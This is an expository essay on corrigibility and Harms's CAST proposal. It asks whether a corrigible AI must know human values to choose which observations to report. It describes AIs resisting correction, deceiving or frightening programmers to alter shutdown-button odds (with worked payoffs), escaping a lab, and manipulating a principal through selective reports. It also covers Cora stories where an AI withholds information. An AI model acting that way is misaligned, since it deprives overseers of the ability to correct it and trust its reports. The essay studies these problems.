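# Does a Corrigible AI Have to Know Our Values to Decide Which Risks to Report?

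## What a corrigible AI is and why it must choose what to report

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to keep the people in charge able to understand, correct, redirect and shut it down, and to actively help them do so. AI safety researchers call the person or group in charge the *principal*, a term from economics. There, the principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to an agent with interests or knowledge of its own. Employers can usually manage this problem because they can fire people. It gets worse as the agent gains power relative to the principal, and an AI more capable than its makers would be the extreme case.

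*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion to the research literature, starting from a reason an AI might resist correction. Suppose an AI picks whatever actions score highest on some measure U, and its programmers later realise that they should have given it a different measure, U*. Switching to U* would lead to a future that scores badly on U, so the AI has a reason to prevent the switch, even if it understands that its programmers meant U* all along. Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible agent. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least tells the programmers about them. And it preserves their power to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

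They then tried to get a small part of this, obedience to a shutdown button, by adding a reward for shutting down to an ordinary goal. This is hard because the AI can gain by changing the chance that the button is pressed. Say the AI scores 10 on its ordinary task if nobody presses the button, scores *c* for shutting down if somebody does, and expects a press with probability one half. Suppose it can also deceive its programmers, which takes 1 point off its task score and cuts the chance of a press to one tenth. Leaving the programmers alone gives an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*. Deceiving them gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*, which is higher whenever *c* is below 7.75. If *c* is large, the AI gains by getting the button pressed instead. If it can frighten its programmers into pressing the button nine times out of ten, again losing 1 point from its task score, then frightening them scores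 higher than leaving them alone whenever *c* is above 10.25. Neither trick helps the AI when *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25, but that range narrows towards exactly 10 as the tricks take fewer points off the task score.

A designer could set *c* to 10 in a toy case like this one, but the resulting AI is only indifferent to the button. It gains nothing by protecting the button or telling anyone that it has stopped working. None of the schemes that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

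### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Soares and most of his co-authors wrote the 2015 paper. Harms thinks the ordinary goal caused the trouble. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that an AI which cares about paperclips, or about happy humans, always has a reason to resist correction, and that this reason conflicts with whatever corrigibility it has. He proposes Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), a plan to train an AI with corrigibility as its only top-level goal.

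Harms argues that a corrigible AI would also be obedient, so it would be useful for more than being corrected. Suppose he tells a perfectly corrigible AI that he made a mistake in building it, because he wanted an AI that was corrigible and also ordered him lunch. The straightforward way for the AI to help him fix that flaw is to order lunch. Any instruction works the same way, as a correction to what the AI would otherwise do.

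The argument for keeping the goal pure is that even a small impurity could lead the AI to resist human control. Harms imagines an AI that is 99% corrigible and 1% devoted to paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would serve the paperclip goal very well and corrigibility very badly, and when the interviewer asked which goal would determine what the AI did, Harms said that you don't know. Adding a good goal causes the same problem. If developers train an AI to be both corrigible and ethical, it will probably learn a crude version of ethics first, and it may then defend that version against people who try to improve it.

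The main alternative to CAST is to give an AI human values directly. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, object that human values are tacit, depend on context and change over time, so developers have little chance of writing them all down or training them in without error. The errors would also last, because an AI with nearly human values that gives happiness slightly too much weight would, like the AI that maximises U, have a reason to stop anyone from adjusting that weight. A near miss on corrigibility seems easier to correct, because an AI that is mostly disposed to help with its own correction will mostly help its developers find what is still wrong with it, at least while it is too weak to overpower them. Harms used to picture this as a ball that lands on the side of a valley and rolls to the bottom, whereas other goals lie on flat ground where the ball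 stays put.

The hope that a near miss on corrigibility can be repaired is weaker than it looked when Harms first set it out. In Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded conversation between Harms and the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, Gillen agreed that corrigibility is a very good target but doubted that engineers could reach it by finding and patching an AI's failures of corrigibility one at a time. He has since persuaded Harms that a small gain in corrigibility may require a large change to the AI's mind, perhaps even a new design. Harms has also found serious flaws in his own formal measure of corrigibility. He still thinks that CAST is the right target, because a near miss on human values offers no comparable hope of repair.

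Harms told 80,000 Hours that the project is "extremely dangerous" and that whoever pursues it threatens everyone on Earth. In the debate he said that nobody should try to build a corrigible superintelligence, and that corrigibility is only the least stupid thing to aim a powerful AI at if companies insist on building one. Some of the danger would remain even if the training worked perfectly, because a purely corrigible AI has no morals of its own and would serve a wicked principal as faithfully as a good one. When he recorded the interview in October 2025, Harms also knew of basically no experiments on corrigibility as he understands it.

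### Why a corrigible AI reports unasked

Harms distinguishes being corrigible from being correctable. He said that GPT-5, the OpenAI model current at the time of the debate, was correctable because it was too weak to stop its developers from changing its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A machine can be correctable in this sense without doing anything to help. A car with faulty brakes is correctable too, even though the driver may not learn about the fault until the brakes fail.

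Suppose an AI's shutdown button breaks. If the AI is merely correctable, it does nothing about the fault, and its operators find out only when they press the button. A corrigible AI would tell them while there was still time to fix it, as Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015.

A principal cannot correct what they do not know about, so an AI whose only goal is to keep its principal able to correct it has to keep its principal informed. Harms includes this in his definition of corrigibility, which requires that the principal stay aware of what is happening as well as able to intervene. He also uses it to distinguish corrigibility from obedience. An obedient AI answers truthfully if the principal has ordered it to, but by default it has no reason to volunteer anything. Harms gives what he admits is a cartoon example, in which an AI would say yes if asked whether it was misaligned, but its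 developers forget to ask. Wilbin's written summary of the 80,000 Hours interview includes "proactively reporting things that might be going wrong" in the definition of corrigibility. Potham and Harms ask for something similar, which they call active transparency. The AI should make its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws comprehensible without waiting for a question, and it should "beep for advice" before an ambiguous or irreversible decision.

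Harms uses the personal assistant as his human example of corrigibility. He told Shapira that even a great assistant is not perfectly corrigible, but that good ones are quite corrigible. When you send them on a task, they come back with a decision they think is yours to make, or with relevant information you might not have.

Harms's comparison is helpful, but it takes a lot for granted. A good assistant also leaves out nearly everything. One who passed on every email and every overheard remark would be worse than no assistant at all. Real assistants don't do this because they know roughly what their employer cares about. They are people themselves, and many have worked for the same employer for years. The comparison shows what good reporting looks like from the principal's side, but not what an AI would need to know to do it.

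### A million readings and five messages

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant. It logs a million readings a day from thermometers, pressure gauges, valves, cameras and door locks, along with records of its own decisions. Its principal is the plant's manager, who has other work to do and reads five messages from it each day. If each message reported one reading, she would see about one in every 200,000.

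The *attention limit* is the small number of reports a principal can read and act on, compared with what the AI observes. The AI's *reporting filter* is the rule or learned habit that determines which observations it brings to the principal unasked. Every AI that faces this limit has a filter, even if nobody designed one. An AI that picks its five messages at random has a filter, though a terrible one, and so does an AI that sends the five most statistically unusual readings of the day.

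On some particular Tuesday the candidates might include these:

- a relief valve that has not moved for a month and may have stuck
- a pump that draws 2% more electricity than it did last week
- a faint smell of solvent in the street behind the plant, well within the legal limit
- a night-shift worker who has begun to skip a checklist
- a run of temperature forecasts in which the AI itself was wrong

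All five are true, and the AI could find hundreds more like them. Merging several into one message helps a little, until the messages become too long to read. Keeping everything in a searchable log doesn't help much either. The manager can search the log for the relief valve only if she is already thinking about relief valves, and a corrigible AI should warn her about the things she hasn't thought of. She could also tell the AI which subjects she wants to hear about, which is sensible but covers only the subjects that occur to her.

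The AI's choice of what to report matters more under CAST than elsewhere, because the plan relies on the principal to catch any flaws left by training. If the AI's reporting habits are slightly wrong, nobody repairs the flaws it fails to mention. The principal also can't tell from the AI's silence whether it was right that there was nothing to report.

Descriptions of corrigible behaviour tend to address what the AI should report only in passing, by referring to what the principal wants. The essay *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), which defends Harms's proposal, lists "alert the user to problems that the user would want to notice" as a corrigible behaviour. Potham and Harms imagine a principal who tells a corrigible AI to maximise company profits. Before it starts, the AI asks whether it should flag negative externalities (harms to people outside the company). This is a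 good question, but the AI could have asked about any number of side effects, and it selected the ones that harm people.

### Knowing values and having them

Whether any of this is a problem for CAST depends on what "knowing our values" means. The phrase can refer to three things. *Value information* is factual knowledge of what someone cares about, such as a historian's knowledge of what medieval monks valued. *Value learning* is the process by which an AI infers what someone cares about from evidence, such as their instructions, complaints or past choices. *Value alignment* means that the AI has the principal's values, or humanity's, as its own goals.

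An AI can have value information without value alignment. The AI that maximises U while knowing that its programmers meant U* is an example, and Soares and colleagues thought it dangerous for this reason. Harms makes the same point with evolution. People understand that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that once led to more children, but they still use contraception. He expects a superintelligent AI to understand human goals better than humans do, but he does not think this understanding would make it share them.

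An AI can also hold information about people's values while corrigibility remains its only goal. Potham and Harms propose comparing several places where a model might keep its understanding of its principal, including their conversation history, a written summary of the principal's preferences, an external memory and the model's own weights. CAST was meant to avoid the need to get values right in advance and install them as the AI's goals, and it never required the AI to be ignorant of what people care about.

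If the plant's AI needs only information about values to choose its five messages, the choice poses no problem for CAST in principle. The AI would use what it knows about people just as it uses what it knows about boiling points. But if it has to share the manager's values to choose well, CAST again faces the problem it was designed to avoid. Value learning is harder to classify. An AI could study the manager closely without adopting her goals, but its reports would be only as good as its study of her. Harms has criticized rival proposals that train an AI to want whatever its principal wants, on the grounds that they move the work of identifying values from training to deployment without eliminating it. A reporting filter that relied on value learning would be open to much the same criticism.

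A defender of CAST can reply in two ways. One is that the AI should report by *correction-relevance*, raising an observation only if it affects the principal's ability to find and fix the AI's flaws and mistakes. The other is that the AI can choose its reports well using a *general model of human concerns*, which is a model of what people typically care about, not fitted to a particular principal.

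## The argument that choosing reports requires knowing values

Both replies respond to the same argument:

1. A capable AI observes far more than its principal can read.
2. It therefore needs a reporting filter, and any filter ranks observations by how important they are.
3. Importance is *value-laden*, which means that nobody can apply the category reliably without information about what people care about.
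4. So the filter needs value information.
5. So corrigibility depends on value learning.

The first three lines are premises and the last two are conclusions. If the last line is true, CAST has a problem. Developers who chose corrigibility because they didn't expect to get human values right would still have to get them right for the AI to tell which problems to report.

A capable AI almost certainly observes more than anyone can read. No one proposes CAST for machines, such as thermostats, that observe so little that a person could read everything they record. Giving the plant's manager a second AI to summarise the first one's million readings would not remove the need for a filter, because the second AI would have to decide what to include in the summary.

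### Filters that do not rank by importance

The claim that any filter ranks observations by importance is false as it stands. The AI that picks its five messages at random doesn't rank observations at all. A smoke detector is a more interesting counterexample because it successfully warns people about fires without representing importance or people. The engineers who set its threshold knew that people want to be warned about fires but don't want an alarm that goes off whenever they make toast.

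The premise therefore has to be weaker. A filter that serves the principal well must rank observations roughly by importance, and it needs information to do so. Engineers can supply that information in advance for hazards they have thought of, as when they fit alarms to a plant's pressure gauges, but not for hazards nobody has thought of, which are the ones for which the manager most needs a capable AI.

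An AI that tries to cover unforeseen hazards by reporting whatever is most unusual still needs to know something about people, because almost everything is unusual under some description. If a camera at the plant counts 41 pigeons on the roof one morning, that may be a record, and so may the longest run of even-numbered readings from a thermometer. Deciding to report pressure records but not pigeon records requires knowing what matters to a plant manager. This method would also miss the relief valve that may have stuck, which isn't unusual because it has done the same thing every day for a month.

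People in AI safety argued over a version of this problem in 2012. Some of them hoped to avoid the dangers of powerful AI by building "tool AI", which would work out answers and display them without acting on them. Their model was Google Maps, which shows you a route and leaves the driving to you. Written as a program, the proposal had four parts. One determined what the user wanted, another predicted the consequences of each option, a third searched for the best option, and the last, a single line of code, reported the result to the user.

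Critics thought that this line hid much of the difficulty. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions, which no player could read. If a tool AI recommends a DNA sequence that codes for a cancer-curing protein, the user can't even check that the protein will fold as the AI predicts. The program therefore needs a standard for a good explanation. One candidate is that the AI should choose the report that brings the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences closest to the truth. That standard depends on which consequences count as relevant, and the program doesn't define this. Google Maps doesn't need a definition because its designers could assume that drivers want to know the distance and the time. Nobody has a similarly short list of what users would want to know from an AI that plans how to treat a disease or run an economy.

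Removing "relevant" and rewarding the AI for accuracy alone doesn't work either. One participant in the debate imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI answers that he will die soon whatever he does, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Because reports change what their readers do, an AI can score well on accuracy by choosing predictions that come true because people read them. If its designers instead reward good results for the user, it has a reason to say false things whenever doing so leads to good results.

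### Importance as a value-laden category

Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, is the main defence of the claim that importance is value-laden. The entry calls a category value-laden if an agent couldn't determine it reliably without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. Its first example is the phrase "important side effect".

Suppose an AI has to cure a patient's cancer without causing any important side effects. If the cure raises the patient's blood level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, this probably doesn't matter much. If it raises their serotonin level by 5% and noticeably changes their mood, most people would say it matters a lot. An AI could know the size of each change and what each molecule does in the body, and still not know which change to mention.

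Arbital also gives a more abstract version of the argument, in which the cure moves variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on from their old values to new ones. If people had a utility function, meaning a rule that scores every outcome by how much they want it, then a variable would be important when a change in it changed the expected score. But there are infinitely many possible utility functions, and different variables matter under different ones. The facts about the variables are the same whichever utility function you pick, so the AI can't work out from those facts which variables belong on the list. At the chemical plant, a manager who worries about the neighbours would want to hear first about the smell of solvent in the street, while one who worries about costs would want to hear first about the pump, and the AI can't learn which manager it has by studying solvents and pumps.

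Writers on corrigibility themselves use value-laden words to describe what they want. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* lists "minimize unwanted impacts" among corrigible behaviours, and has the AI ask about its plans as much as the user is likely to want. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, uses "corrigible" broadly and wants a corrigible AI to help "avoid unpleasant surprises". The AI can measure how surprising an event is by comparing it with a forecast, but it can't tell whether the event is unpleasant that way.

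Arbital's entry also claims that the boundary around the important variables is complicated. Even if an AI already has good concepts for thyroid and serotonin, its programmers might need a very long message to specify that boundary exactly. People tend not to notice this because they use their own values to sort the variables, and the result feels like common sense. The entry notes that even "poison" is partly a judgement about what is bad for people, and that people disagree about whether vodka qualifies.

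A complicated boundary causes the most trouble in new cases. In another of Arbital's examples, programmers teach an AI the category "person" by telling it that Alice, Bob and Carol are people and that rocks and shoes are not. They don't think to include a human brain frozen in the hope that it can be revived. By many physical measures a frozen brain is more like a rock than Alice, so the simplest category that fits the programmers' examples would probably leave it out. Anyone who wanted the AI to avoid harming people would want it to treat the brain as a person until it had good reason not to.

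If the freezer begins to fail, the AI has to decide whether to report it. An AI that had learned what to report in ordinary warehouses might treat the fault as no more important than a broken ice machine. It would make this mistake in a case nobody foresaw, when the principal is also least likely to notice the problem without help.

Part of Arbital's argument is that importance falls on the "ought" side of David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, so an AI that gets better at factual questions won't necessarily learn which variables are important. This supports less than it seems to, because whether a change in serotonin matters to a particular patient is a fact about that patient. A doctor or an AI could learn it by asking, and an AI could also predict it from the complaints of earlier patients. An AI could not deduce human concerns from first principles, but that is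 much less of a worry if it has read a large part of what people have written. Only experiments can show how much today's models have picked up. This objection doesn't refute the premise that importance is value-laden, because the AI still needs information about what people care about, even if that information is easy to get.

### Reporting any impact

Arbital suggests that the programmers tell the AI to cure the cancer with as few side effects of any kind as possible, and to check the remaining ones with its operator, so that it doesn't have to recognise which impacts are important. "Any impact" includes everything that people care about, along with a great deal that they don't, but it may be much easier to describe than "important impact". Arbital compares it to a library that holds every possible book, which contains less information than a library with only one. A short program can print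 every possible book, whereas a program that prints only *Middlemarch* has to contain the novel in some form.

This is sensible as a limit on what an AI does. An AI can choose a plan that changes little, which leaves its operator only a few side effects to check. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes low-impact behaviour one of five separate parts of a corrigible AI's goal, alongside deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and a bounded reward for the task.

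Minimizing side effects works much less well as a rule for what to report, because an AI has much less control over what there is to observe. It can look for a cancer cure with fewer side effects, but it can't make the chemical plant produce fewer readings. Even for the cancer cure, the list of effects to report could be very long. Suppose the gentlest available drug changes 2,000 quantities that a laboratory could measure, and the patient would care about ten of them. A doctor who reads five findings a day would need 400 days to get through the list. If the AI presents the findings in random order, she will find one that matters to the patient about once every 40 days.

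The AI could report the largest changes first, but the two changes in Arbital's example are the same size, so this wouldn't separate them. The size of a change also depends on how you measure it. If a room warms from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius, its temperature rises by 5% on the Celsius scale but by about 0.3% on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. The AI could avoid the problem of units by comparing each change with the normal variation in that quantity, but then it would report whatever was most unusual, including the pigeons, to the manager.

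Reporting every impact can still be useful. A machine with a dozen moving parts could report every fault, and a plant could log every reading in case somebody needs it later. But when there are more impacts than the principal has time to read, a filter that reports all of them leaves her to do the sorting she needed the filter for.

### The valet and the photographs

If the filter needs value information, the AI has to get it from somewhere, so the last step of the argument is that the AI must learn what its principal values. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued for a strong version of this in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). He imagined a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is writing his will and has to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photograph albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet could influence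 the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top, which would clearly be manipulation. Giving the billionaire a representative selection would be much better. Better still, the valet could ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and choose representative photographs relevant to them.

The valet acts as a reporting filter, and the billionaire's limited time is the attention limit. Even when told to be representative, the valet still has to choose what to represent equally, since a selection that gives equal space to every year may not give equal space to every grandnephew.

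Armstrong then considers harder versions of the case. In one, the billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews are kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't obvious whether a corrigible valet should coax him or quietly include photographs that show who flatters him. In another, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is badly mistaken about what he was like then.

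In the last version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could get him to focus on administrative costs, animals, health or people like himself, and any of these would broadly fit what he already believes. This version is the hardest for a reporting filter. The plant's AI could at least try to find out what the manager cares about and sort its messages accordingly, but the billionaire doesn't yet have detailed views about charity, and the views he forms will depend on what the valet chooses to show him.

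Armstrong thought that an AI could learn to avoid obvious kinds of manipulation, such as threats, tricks and emotional abuse, but that this would be pointless if the AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. We would then have to judge corrigibility by its results, comparing the beliefs and values the person ended up with to some idealised version of those they should have ended up with. An AI able to make that comparison would have done almost all the work of establishing people's true values, and Armstrong asked why it shouldn't then maximise those values directly. He allowed that an AI might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, and he thought weaker forms of corrigibility could be useful as "training wheels" while people worked out the rest.

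Christiano replied in a comment on Armstrong's essay that we don't have to define corrigibility by its outcomes, because we can ask what the AI is trying to do. If asked whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He can therefore ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it admits to trying to change his beliefs in a way he doesn't endorse, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. Christiano thought that an AI that gets through many rounds of this must be either behaving corrigibly or maintaining an elaborate set of lies, with no unclear cases in between.

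Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied similarly. He thinks of corrigibility as wanting to help people and knowing something about how to do it, including that one could be wrong about what they value. On this view, the valet's advice to look at administrative costs is corrigible if he gives it because the billionaire is very frugal, but incorrigible if he gives it because charities with simple accounts are easier for the valet to assess. Shah added that, ideally, the AI would describe all the approaches that might convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse.

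Armstrong agreed that Christiano's version of corrigibility was better than the others he had seen, but said that it doesn't help much when the AI has to determine someone's preferences, as in the charity case, and that it relies heavily on the AI successfully informing the person. An AI can mislead someone with true answers. For example, an AI that was manipulating the billionaire could truthfully tell him that it was trying to let him write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified.

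Wei Dai, a computer scientist, described a case in which the AI has no ulterior motive. It thinks a user should consider whether to value something new, and offers to lay out the arguments for and against. Its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight. The user asks plenty of questions, gets honest answers and still ends up with a mistaken value. Dai worried that small errors of this kind could compound. Christiano replied that he wasn't hoping for an AI that removes the possibility of moral error. The two agreed that the problem was separate from corrigibility but disagreed about how urgent it was.

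Christiano and Shah have a good answer to the claim that an AI must establish people's true values before it can count as corrigible. Their answer is that an assistant who tries to keep you informed but misjudges what you want to hear has not betrayed you. But this concerns the AI's motives, and an AI with good motives can still choose the wrong things to report. Suppose the plant's AI wrongly believes that the manager cares more about electricity bills than about the neighbours, so it reports the pump and leaves out the smell of solvent. If she asks what it is trying to do, it will truthfully say that it is trying to tell her what matters most to her. She could find the mistake only by asking what it had left out, and the full answer would be nearly a million readings long. Shah's example also assumes some knowledge of values, because the valet has to know that the billionaire is frugal.

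You could call the plant AI's mistake a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. Christiano and Shah define corrigibility by what the AI is trying to do, so that seems right under their definitions. This answer is less reassuring for CAST, because a flaw that the AI leaves out by an honest mistake still goes unrepaired.

### A rough understanding of values

In 2024, after Harms published his formal measure of corrigibility, a reader raised a version of this objection. The measure rewards an AI for increasing the principal's power to shape the world through their own actions. To prevent manipulation, it also penalises the AI for changing the principal's values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The reader said he had long been sceptical of proposals for avoiding the need to understand human values. If we don't understand our values, he asked, how can we stop our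 own AIs, or anyone else's, from manipulating them? He thought that Harms's work confirmed the worry, and that there had been essentially no progress on it for years.

Harms largely accepted the criticism. He admitted that under his measure the AI would have to learn roughly what people value, because otherwise it couldn't tell which of its actions would disturb those values. He still thought that corrigibility was a way to avoid needing to understand values in advance, which he regarded as different from the AI having to learn them. Potham and Harms later made a similar distinction when they described CAST as a shift away from "static value-loading", in which developers fix an AI's values during training.

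The distinction is reasonable and answers the charge that CAST has gone back on its promise, since developers don't have to write down what people care about if the AI can work it out later. However, Harms was talking about how to avoid damaging the principal's values, which an AI could do by staying out of the manager's way. It can't inform her that way, and an understanding of her values that is good enough to avoid damaging them may not be good enough to choose five messages out of a million readings. Harms had also acknowledged in the essay that set out the measure that it has no term for warning the principal about outcomes they failed to foresee.

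To teach an AI what manipulation is, Harms proposed starting with familiar tasks, collecting conservative and uncontroversial examples of manipulation in them, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else until experiments showed that it was safe to relax. The reader feared that these examples would mix several different ideas of manipulation, and that only luck would then determine whether the AI generalised from them sensibly. Teaching reporting in the same way would raise an extra difficulty. Passivity is a safe default for avoiding manipulation because doing nothing usually does no harm, but an AI that should have given a warning does harm by keeping quiet.

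### Using knowledge of values without pursuing them

Wilbin introduces the interview with Harms by saying that Harms wants us to give AIs "no values at all". Harms means values that the AI would pursue. If he meant that a corrigible AI should also know nothing about what people value, the argument from reporting would defeat his proposal. But an AI can know our values without pursuing them, as a good con man knows what his victim cares about. It is also possible to want to serve someone's interests without knowing what they are. A new assistant may be devoted to her employer's interests and still get them wrong for the first month.

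Developers who want to give an AI human values as its goals need to get those values right by the time it is strong enough to resist correction. Like the AI that maximises U, it would have no reason to act on a better understanding of human values that it gained later. Under CAST, the AI can safely gain this understanding late, because it already has its goal and whatever it learns about people helps it to inform them better. This is an advantage for CAST, but it depends on training having produced a corrigible AI, and the AI's early reports will be poor if it starts out knowing little about its principal.

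Harms gives an example in which using what you know about someone differs from acting on it. Alice writes on her blog that she eats ice cream to cheer herself up. One day she is sad, and she sends her AI to buy groceries, with no ice cream on the list. A sale at the shop leaves some money over, and the AI predicts that Alice would want it to spend the money on ice cream if she were there. Harms asks what an AI trained for corrigibility would be taught to do here, and whether training for full alignment with Alice's values would give a different answer.

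Harms didn't answer the question there, but another of his examples suggests what he would say. Suppose on Monday he wants to become someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thinks a corrigible AI should ignore the wish and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. By the same reasoning, Alice's AI wouldn't buy the ice cream. It could still tell her there was money left over, and it would use its knowledge of Alice to pick that fact out of everything it had seen on the trip.

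The distinction is harder to maintain for reports than for groceries, because a report is also an action and the AI can often predict its effects. Suppose Alice's AI expects that if it mentions the money, she will spend it on something she later regrets. An AI that pursued her values might decide not to tell her. A corrigible AI would tell her, because it aims to leave the decision with her rather than select facts to produce the decision she would be happiest with. Similarly, if Armstrong's valet withheld a photograph because he was sure it would lead the billionaire to make a will he didn't really want, the valet would be acting on the billionaire's behalf instead of informing him.

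Harms also thinks it would be dangerous to build an AI whose goal was to give people what they want. He grants that "help the principal get what they want" is a simpler goal than a complete list of human values, since the AI would work out the details itself. But such an AI might change its principal into someone whose desires are easy to satisfy, such as someone who wants paperclips. A reporting filter with that goal could choose messages that gradually persuaded the plant's manager to expect less of the plant.

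### How much the argument establishes

The argument's weakest conclusion is that a corrigible AI needs some information about values to report well. The premises support this if the claim about filters is limited to filters that serve their principal. The information can come from thresholds that engineers chose, from the AI's general knowledge of people, or from a conversation with the principal. CAST can accept all of these sources because none of them changes the AI's goal. A defender of CAST who rejects even this conclusion would have to show that the AI can choose its reports by looking only for flaws in itself and its work, without considering what anyone cares about.

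The premises show that the AI needs information about what people care about, but not how much it needs or whose concerns the information has to describe. They don't establish the stronger conclusion, roughly stated in the argument's last line, that the AI must learn its own principal's values in detail before it can be corrigible. Most plant managers would want to hear about a stuck relief valve, and an AI could know that without having studied its own manager. It would need to know more about her to choose between reporting the pump and reporting the smell of solvent. How often such a choice decides whether something serious goes unreported is partly an empirical question, though mathematical results on ranking information can also help answer it. The charity case is the best evidence for the stronger conclusion, but there the billionaire has asked the valet to help him form his values,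 which is much more than asking for a warning when something goes wrong.

The premises are only about what the AI has to know, so they don't support the strongest conclusion, that the AI must have human values as its own goals. If that conclusion were true, CAST would have gained nothing. Armstrong came close to it when he asked why an AI that had worked out our true values shouldn't just maximise them. Harms could answer that the AI may have worked them out wrongly, and that an AI that is still corrigible will let its principal correct the mistake.

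## Thought experiments on reporting only what bears on correction

A defender of CAST can try to keep the principal's concerns out of the reporting filter. Under correction-relevance, the AI would report exactly those observations that affect its principal's power to correct it, regardless of whether the principal would care about them. This is appealing in cases like a broken off switch, which stops people from correcting an AI whatever their values are.

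Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* presents the most ambitious version of the hope behind this reply. A corrigible AI would think about itself as its makers do, as something unfinished that may contain errors which people outside it want to find. Arbital suggests that this attitude may have a compact core that doesn't depend on what humans value, so that aliens trying to build a corrigible AI would arrive at the same core. If so, the AI might be able to use that core to work out what to report. Alien engineers who cared nothing for music or fresh air would still want to hear that their machine had stopped receiving their commands. In *0. CAST*, the overview of his plan, Harms likewise describes corrigibility as a simple property that produces obedience, transparency and caution. Arbital is more wary of relying on such a core, because it is hard to see how anyone could test whether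 it would survive a large gain in intelligence after being trained into an AI. Arbital would therefore also keep specific safeguards, such as a suspend button.

At the chemical plant, the AI could sort some of the risks by their relevance to correction, without studying the manager. Its run of bad temperature forecasts qualifies because it may point to a fault in the AI. The stuck relief valve qualifies if an explosion could kill the manager or destroy the controls she uses to stop the AI. The night-shift worker's checklist qualifies if it includes checks on the AI, and the pump's extra electricity use qualifies only if the AI's own decisions caused it. The smell of solvent is harder to classify. If it comes from a process the AI runs, the AI may have made a mistake, but whether it did seems to depend on whether the manager minds a faint, legal smell.

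### Cora and Prince

In 2024, Harms tried out his idea of corrigibility in short stories about Cora, a purely corrigible, somewhat genie-like household servant, and her principal, Prince. The table covers eight of the stories in which she has to decide what to tell him unasked.

| What Cora notices | What she tells Prince | What decides it | Does the decision draw on what he values? |
|---|---|---|---|
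| A bird outside the window | Nothing | Her thoughts about it seem sound, and telling him would distract him | No |
| A candle burning in an empty room | That she has put it out | He can relight a candle, but he can't get burnt wax back | A little: she assumes he might mind losing the wax, or might have wanted the light |
| A rusty nail sticking out of the garage wall | That she has removed it | He can't correct her if he is dead or very sick, and a guest's injury might be permanent | Not for his own safety, but partly for his guests' |
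| A toxic by-product building up in a factory she built for him | The danger, the options and their likely consequences | People could die, and she leaves the decision to him | Not on his own values, since she expects him to ignore it, but on what people generally count as serious harm |
| Strangers dying around the world | That it may be a mistake to let them die | She is sure he cares about many of them | Yes |
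| Strong evidence that his god doesn't exist | At first, only a question about how to handle such information | It may help him correct her, but it could also leave him unable to function normally | Partly: she has to know what his faith means to him |
| Prince losing fitness as she takes over his manual work | Nothing until he is less happy and less healthy | She considers each task separately | No |
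| A cheap rice-flour treatment for stomach ulcers | Nothing, though she records it in her journal | The news would add less to his power to correct her than it would cost in attention | No |

Harms wrote the stories to show what a corrigible AI should do, not how to build one, and he included some to show what is unpleasant about such an AI. Even one invented case can refute a general claim. If Cora ever decides what to report by considering what Prince cares about, her filter isn't free of his values. And if she applies correction-relevance faithfully and he still ends up ignorant of something he badly wanted to know, the standard isn't enough. But the stories can't show how an AI trained to behave like Cora would act in situations Harms didn't imagine, or how often the awkward cases would come up.

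The thought experiments also make Cora's job look easier than it would be. Harms has already picked out the candle from everything else in the room before Cora notices it. A real AI would have to make that selection itself, which is most of what a reporting filter does. Harms also warns that people can easily gloss over difficulties by imagining a corrigible AI as a helpful human servant. Readers who find Cora's choices obvious may be relying on their own common sense, which her standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

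To learn more from cases like these, Harms has suggested that researchers give people a short explanation of corrigibility, ask them what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in new situations, and have several judges score the answers. He thinks agreement would suggest that corrigibility is a single coherent idea, while disagreement would be "a strong blow against CAST". One early reader has already told him that the stories didn't come across as parts of one concept. Agreement wouldn't prove that people had reached their answers without using values, though, because they would have many values in common.

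### Faults and dangers

Correction-relevance works best on faults in Cora herself. She doesn't tell Prince about the bird because her thoughts have a logical explanation, regardless of whether he likes birds. She would have told him if they had seemed illogical. In another story, her thinking about biology and medicine grows so complicated that he may soon be unable to find the errors in it. She warns him, offers to teach him some biology and write a book about her current views, and suggests that she then forget her stranger beliefs. In a story that Harms added later, Cora finds that her idea of who Prince is has split into several, including his memories and his legal identity, which makes "what Prince wants" ambiguous. She treats this as a warning sign and tells him as soon as she can. Researchers have also tried to train real models to make reports like these.

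The standard can also give Cora reasons to keep quiet. She counts Prince's attention as part of his power to correct her, even when he is busy with something unrelated to her, because he will correct her better if he has room to think. This handles the limit on his attention elegantly, but Harms gives an example where it goes wrong. When Prince is trying to relax after a stressful week, Cora half-follows him around the house so that he will keep noticing her and can correct her flaws. She leaves him alone only after he explains that he needs rest to correct her well.

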